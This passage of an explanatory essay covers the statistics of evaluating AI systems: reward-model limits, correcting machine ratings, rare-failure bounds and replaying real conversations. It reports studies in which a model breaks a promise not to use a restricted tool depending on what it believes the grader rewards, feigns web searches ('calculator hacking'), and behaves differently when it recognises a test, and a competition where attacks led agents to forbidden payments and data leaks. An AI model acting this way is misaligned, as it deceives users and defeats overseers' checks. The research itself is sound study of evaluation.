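The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because reward models work by exploiting similarities between answers. But when Aouad and colleagues trained real reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain still grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. The square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in their main experiment, and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. Both this study and the earlier one used a large reward model in place of human raters, so neither captures mistakes that human raters share.

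Moderate optimisation can improve a model's results in real votes. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators with a mixture of written criteria and a reward based on 5 million votes. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live leaderboard, where people vote.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong goal tends to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount gives good results. How far these conditions hold for real systems is an open question. One precaution is to keep updating the goal. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new human feedback throughout training prevented their programs from exploiting weaknesses in the predictor.

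### Systems that learn what the grader wants

Premise 2 can also be true because a system behaves differently when it expects a rating. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether training encourages this. A grader is whatever scores a system's outputs, such as a reward model. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a system that does what they want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards.

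To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented articles and reports. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The difference in how often the two copies showed the behaviour is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite.

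They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
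|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also tended to grow on choices with no moral content, such as between two equivalent ways of writing a loop in a program. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more obedient in general. A separate test used another model, gpt-oss-120b. A version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points on one coding choice, compared with 33 for the original.

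These results don't show how a released product behaves, since developers add safety training before release and o3 is now an old model. They do show that ratings can mislead for a reason unrelated to the number of inputs. The behaviour behind the late model's 9% depended on what the model had learned about the grader. A rater who saw only those conversations would have taken it for honesty and approved, but those ratings would not predict what the model would do if the grader changed or went away.

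### Correcting machine ratings with human ones

If a predictor is biased, a small number of human ratings can measure the bias and remove it. The technique is called prediction-powered inference. Let a machine rate N answers, and let both the machine and people rate a further n, drawn at random from the same source. The corrected estimate is

average machine rating on the N answers + average of (human rating − machine rating) on the n answers.

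Suppose a machine rates 100,000 answers and approves 80%. On another 1,000 answers, rated by both people and the machine, the machine approves 81% and people approve 73%. The machine's approval rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%. This estimate is right on average even if the machine's ratings are very inaccurate, but inaccurate ratings make it less precise. If people and the machine disagree on 15% of answers in this example, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on 1,400 human ratings alone.

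Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any such correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the machine's ratings and the true ones, each human rating can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary human ratings, however many answers the machine rates. They then proved that when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated system's answers, ρ² is at most one half. Machine ratings can then at best halve the number of human ratings needed.

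For example, suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are right 85% of the time. Even if the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, its 150 mistakes are correct answers marked wrong, so most of the 250 answers it marks wrong are correct. The correlation between its verdicts and the true ones is then 0.58, and each human rating is as informative as at most 1.5 ratings without the judge. In the researchers' experiments, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged much weaker ones.

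They also showed that high agreement with people does not guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time could overrate one system by 5 points and underrate another by 5, reversing a lead of nearly 10. The whole ranking can even be reversed if several systems are right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right. The judge then marks each of a system's additional correct answers as wrong, so the best system gets the lowest score.

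The limit of two does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a judge made only a tenth as many mistakes as the system, each human rating could be as useful as up to 20 collected without the judge. The same mathematics applies if cheap ratings from the public replace the machine's and a few experts supply the corrections. But if the public is right less often than the system, public ratings can save at most half of the experts' work.

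AutoEval ranks new models without any votes on them. It assumes that the reward model does not favour the new system, and its record since April 2026 is a good reason to accept that assumption. Prediction-powered inference does not need this assumption, but it requires almost as many human votes as an ordinary poll. In an evenly matched contest, a predictor that matches 66% of votes has a correlation of only 0.32 with them, so using 1,000 votes to correct its predictions gives about the same precision as 1,110 votes alone. A platform can reasonably use AutoEval for a quick estimate and then collect votes to confirm it, as Arena does.

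### Whether the predictor only moves the problem

A reward model is also a neural network, and its input space is larger than that of the system it rates because it takes in both the prompt and the answer. Nobody can check its predictions on all those inputs either.

For average-case claims, people need to check a predictor on only a random sample of the inputs people send. Its mistakes on inputs that nobody sends don't affect the estimate of average quality, and people can measure the average effect of its other mistakes on the sample. 18,400 votes are enough to measure a predictor's accuracy to within one percentage point, just as they are for a system's approval rate. People have to keep checking as new systems appear, because each one writes new kinds of answers and developers may have trained it against a similar reward model.

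To conclude from a predictor's scores that a system never gives a dangerous answer, one would have to know that the predictor never gives a dangerous answer a good score, which is also a worst-case claim about a black box. Checking every input is infeasible even with a very fast predictor. At a trillion answers a second, rating one answer to every five-token input would take more than 300,000 years. The predictor may also miss the same failures that human raters missed, because a reward model that learned from people who never saw a certain kind of failure has had little chance to learn to recognise it.

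A predictor can still help people find dangerous answers. Suppose 10 of a system's 10 million answers are dangerous, and a predictor flags 9 of them along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. People can then find those 9 by reading about 10,000 answers instead of 10 million. But they can't tell from the flagged answers how many dangerous ones the predictor missed.

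## Rare failures and failures that someone provokes

People who check a random sample of a system's answers and find nothing dangerous learn that dangerous answers can't be very common in ordinary use, but not that the system never gives them. Premise 3, that choosing well requires knowing a system's behaviour on nearly all inputs, is false when the choice depends on average performance, but much closer to the truth when it depends on the system never failing badly.

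### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails badly with probability p each time someone uses it, and people rate n answers drawn at random from ordinary use. The chance that all n are free of failures is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. The borderline is

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million ratings with no failures. Hoeffding's bound, which does not use the fact that no failures occurred, would require 1.8 trillion. If one of the 3 million ratings reveals a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 in a million.

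A product with a billion conversations a day could collect 3 million ratings a day if users rated only one conversation in 300. But a failure that occurs in one conversation in a million would still happen 1,000 times a day.

Raters also miss some failures. If they notice only a fraction d of them, they report one with probability pd. The rule then limits pd to 3/n, so the limit on p is 3/(nd).

| Clean ratings | Failure rate still possible | Failures per day in a billion conversations | The same, if raters notice one failure in ten |
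|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 10 |

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted about 70% of a trained model's wrong answers, so d was about 0.3. At that rate, 10 million clean ratings would bound the failure rate only as tightly as 3 million from raters who caught every failure. A platform could estimate d by planting known failures among the answers and counting how many the raters catch, although planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones. If raters can't notice a certain kind of failure, d is zero for that kind, and no number of ratings can put an upper limit on how often it occurs.

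Suppose people with perfect judgment rated every answer a system gave for a year and found no failures. By the rule of three, the expected number of failures in the next year of equal use could still be as high as three, whether each year had a million conversations or a trillion. That would be an excellent record for most products, but three failures are too many if each could kill thousands of people. The calculation holds only if people use the system next year as they did this year.

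### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Butler and Finelli (1993) described this problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years.

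The two NASA researchers examined two possible shortcuts. The first was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. This works well if the versions fail independently, but engineers would have to show that the versions almost never fail together, which means measuring another extremely rare event. Voting among crowd raters likewise doesn't correct an error that the raters share.

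Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use but can process ten a second in testing, the test takes only 1.3 years. A company can speed up the testing of an AI model in a similar way by running many copies at once. With a million copies, 10 billion hours of testing would take about 14 months. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If people make those decisions, running more copies of the model doesn't speed up that step.

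Johnson and Butler found no way to solve the problem by testing, so in *Design for Validation* they turned to mathematical proof, which they considered practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that one can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would pass the test only 5%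 of the time, because they would average about three deaths over those miles. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This resembles the proposal for rating AI systems, in which ordinary users would also supply the trials. But the cars' users would suffer the crashes before anyone knew how safe the cars were.

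Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other evidence too. According to GlobalSpec, they suggested simulators, mathematical modelling, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies. Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that miles driven without incident should add to the confidence developers already have, since nobody would build an autonomous car without taking many precautions.

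Earlier evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose design reviews and simulations justify 90% confidence that a system essentially never fails in a certain way, and the only alternative is that it fails once in a million uses. About 750,000 trials without a failure would then reduce the remaining doubt from 10% to 5%. Someone who began with even odds would need about 2.9 million to reach the same 5%. But if the reviews and simulations don't justify 90% confidence, the smaller test will give false reassurance.

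### Sampling where failures are likely

With a random sample, raters spend most of their effort on inputs that a good system handles well. Importance sampling, a standard remedy, draws more often from inputs that seem likely to cause failures, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling. If input x makes up a share p(x) of all use but the method draws it with probability s(x), a failure on x counts as p(x)/s(x) of a failure.

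For example, suppose 10 of 100,000 equally common inputs always cause failures, and all 10 belong to a group of 1,000. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would find one failure on average. If half the sample came from the suspect group and half from all the inputs, it would find about 50, each given a weight of about 0.02. Both methods give an average estimate of one failure in 10,000, but the estimate based on 50 failures is much more precise.

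Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where "five nines" means 99.999% reliable. They wrote nine problems with blanks for names and numbers. Each problem had about 100,000 possible versions, which they assumed were equally common. They tried some versions, noted which names and numbers appeared in the failures, and drew those more often in the next round. They always drew some versions at random as well, so that they never excluded any. After ten rounds, they estimated the failure rate.

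This works because failures tend to cluster. On one problem about golf balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b occurred when two sevenths of the balls were blue. The researchers tested three small models and counted a failure only when most of several answers were wrong. In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, their method needed 156 times fewer trials than random sampling. More often the reduction was less than tenfold, and in some cases there was none.

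The failure rates they could measure were mostly well above one in 100,000. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%. When a model had no failures in a million trials, they could conclude only that its failure rate was below 5.3 in a million, which is the rule of three at a stricter confidence level. If the early rounds find no failures, there is nothing to guide the search. The method also needs a list of blanks and an answer key, which free-text conversations don't have.

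*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to the many answers a model might give to one input. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

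To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and gave less weight to those the original model was less likely to write. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Their results also show that the risk from one input can be a poor guide to the risk from another. When a different AI model reworded the requests without trying to defeat any safeguards, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is hard to trust because the researchers checked their method against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request. At the higher figure, a harmful answer would turn up within a few thousand tries.

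The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which ordinary raters don't have, and relies on an AI judge to recognise harm. It also makes no assumption about how often people send each request, so it can't by itself give a failure rate for a product.

### Learning from near misses

Some failures come in degrees, so mild cases can lead researchers to severe ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this to estimate how often a prompt makes a model produce at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes a lot of computing power. Their method has four steps:

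1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and find the length that a tenth of its answers exceed.
2. Make small changes to the prompts behind that longest tenth, keeping only changes whose answers still exceed that length, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
3. Find the length that a tenth of the new answers exceed, and repeat.
4. When more than a tenth of the answers reach 20,000 tokens, multiply the shares together.

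For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its "high" setting, the successive lengths were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last group, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. The estimate used 3,700 trials. Random sampling with the same number of trials would have found about one such answer. GPT-5.4, on its highest setting, had a rate of 1.3%.

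These rates apply to a very artificial set of prompts. The researchers turned random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small language model, and they warn that the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They also tested ten open-weight models, and some of those estimates changed by as much as a hundredfold when a different small model was used to create the prompts. The method agreed with random sampling in the four cases where they compared the two, but they did not check the rarest failures. The method also needs a way to measure progress towards the failure. This is possible for length, because an answer can get gradually longer, but an otherwise excellent answer that includes one fatal dose may have no milder version to start from.

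Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, took similar steps inside the model rather than in the prompt. They changed the numbers the model computes just before it chooses the next token. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's first choice on random inputs from each of eight specified distributions. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The models had only one, two or four layers, so earlier researchers could measure these probabilities directly by running about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. Rival methods that searched for inputs that produced the token often found none and estimated the probability as zero.

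An estimate of zero is dangerous if the true rate is one in a million and millions of people use the system. To compare methods fairly, Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that can penalise underestimates more heavily. If the true rate is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

L = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With α = 2 and a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. With α = 1.5, the two penalties are equal.

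The choice of α changed which method performed best. With α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the best older one on two model sizes and tied on the third. With α = 2, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. Someone choosing a method should therefore decide beforehand how much worse false reassurance is than a false alarm.

### Extrapolating from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to predict failures in much larger ones. They measured the probability that each prompt would produce a bad answer, even if the answer it happened to produce was harmless. They then looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the probability for the worst prompt one would expect among n, they found that it roughly followed

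−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten worst prompts in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. The formula then predicts about one in 15,000 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in 3,000 for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also used 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts would produce a specific harmful answer, and these forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 20. These errors are large, but the forecasts may still be useful to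 a developer who would otherwise see no failures.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than generating and judging thousands of answers. An ordinary rating gives much less information because it covers only one answer to the prompt.

The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, that attackers don't adapt to the model, and that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues checked the trend for up to three further orders of magnitude. For a test of 1,000 prompts, that extends to a million prompts, far fewer than the billion conversations a popular product may handle in a day.

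### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried a more direct way to predict how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, the same graders examined its real conversations to check the predictions.

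The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For banned content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

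However, the simulation was no better overall for GPT-5.4 than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates changed little. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, many of which they think engineers can fix.

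The method assumes that future users will behave like past ones. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Outsiders can use public chat logs instead, but predictions based on one such collection, WildChat, were less accurate.

Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss it, because it would have only about a 10% chance of appearing even once.

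Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, which matters because models may behave differently when they detect one. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. Simulated conversations looked much more like real ones. In traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested far more often than in real use. Williams and colleagues found that such reasoning also affected its decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations.

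### People who search for failures

The sampling argument so far assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, whether real or artificial. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing inputs deliberately. Random ratings estimate an average failure rate, weighted by how often each input is used. An attacker wants an input that is likely to cause a failure, however rarely ordinary users send it. Suppose one message always makes an AI agent send money to a stranger, and ordinary users would send that message once in a trillion conversations. A billion ratings with no failures would correctly show that the failure is extremely rare in ordinary use. But an attacker who found the message could send it every minute and publish it for others to copy. The average failure rate would then rise even though the system had not changed.

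Raters judge whatever answer comes up, while people who search for failures use each answer to decide what to try next and can pass successful ideas on to others.

*Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 succeeded. Some successful attempts led agents to take forbidden financial actions or reveal data without permission.

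That is a success rate of about 3.3%, but it depends on the participants' skill and persistence, so it isn't a failure rate for ordinary use. Such a rate also wouldn't stop a persistent attacker, who would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts if each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance. Zou and colleagues turned the most effective attacks into a standard test for 19 models, and nearly all the models broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

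They also found little connection between an agent's resistance to attack and its size or capability. A vote that identifies the most capable agent may therefore be little help in finding the one that is hardest to attack.

Searching for failures can reveal them but can't show that there are none, as Dijkstra said of testing, and the next person may think of something new. Jones and colleagues note that a search can also find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones in places it doesn't cover. A random sample is therefore a better guide to how often ordinary users will encounter failures. A bank that gives an agent access to customers' accounts also needs the search, because someone may provoke a failure deliberately.

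### What could support a worst-case claim

The simplest approach is to restrict the inputs until people can check them all. A museum could offer visitors 500 fixed questions and store one answer to each. A few volunteers could check all 500 answers in a day, and visitors would see only those answers. For Kim and colleagues' mathematics problems, 1,000 people could check every version of one problem by rating 100 stored answers each. This works today, but only for narrow uses. If the museum adds a box where visitors can type anything, the checks no longer cover everything they might ask.

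Developers can also restrict what a system can do. An agent with no access to a payment system can't send anyone money, whatever a user types. Such limits hold for every possible input, but they make the agent less useful, and they can't stop it from giving bad advice.

A mathematical proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could test. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program puts every possible list in order, although there are infinitely many lists. Whether such a proof is possible depends on whether the program has a structure that people can reason about and whether they can state exactly what it should do, rather than on the number of inputs itself.

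Large language models are poorly suited to proof on both counts. Developers train them instead of designing each step, so they don't meet Johnson and Butler's condition, and "dangerous medical advice" has no exact definition that a proof could use. Proof is more practical for the ordinary software around the model. If a hospital's program accepts a dose only as a number in a fixed field, engineers could prove that it blocks every dose above a set maximum, whatever the model writes. That would rule out one kind of lethal error, but the program could still accept a dose below the maximum that is wrong for the patient.

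The third possibility is to study how a model works inside, as Dijkstra recommended for conventional programs. Parulekar and Liu's method can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for single tokens in models with up to four layers. It relies on an assumption about the usual pattern of a model's internal activity, and where that assumption was wrong, some estimates were much too low. Parulekar and Liu also describe research that calculates such probabilities from a network's structure without sampling, but so far it applies to networks with random settings and simple inputs, not to trained language models.

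A model's written reasoning is also useful evidence, because it can reveal an intention that isn't apparent in the final answer. OpenAI's graders read it when looking for deception and similar misbehaviour. In Williams and colleagues' test on WildChat, removing the reasoning increased the average error for these kinds of misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. They warn that future models may reason less clearly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. Even honest reasoning would explain only the answers a model has already given.
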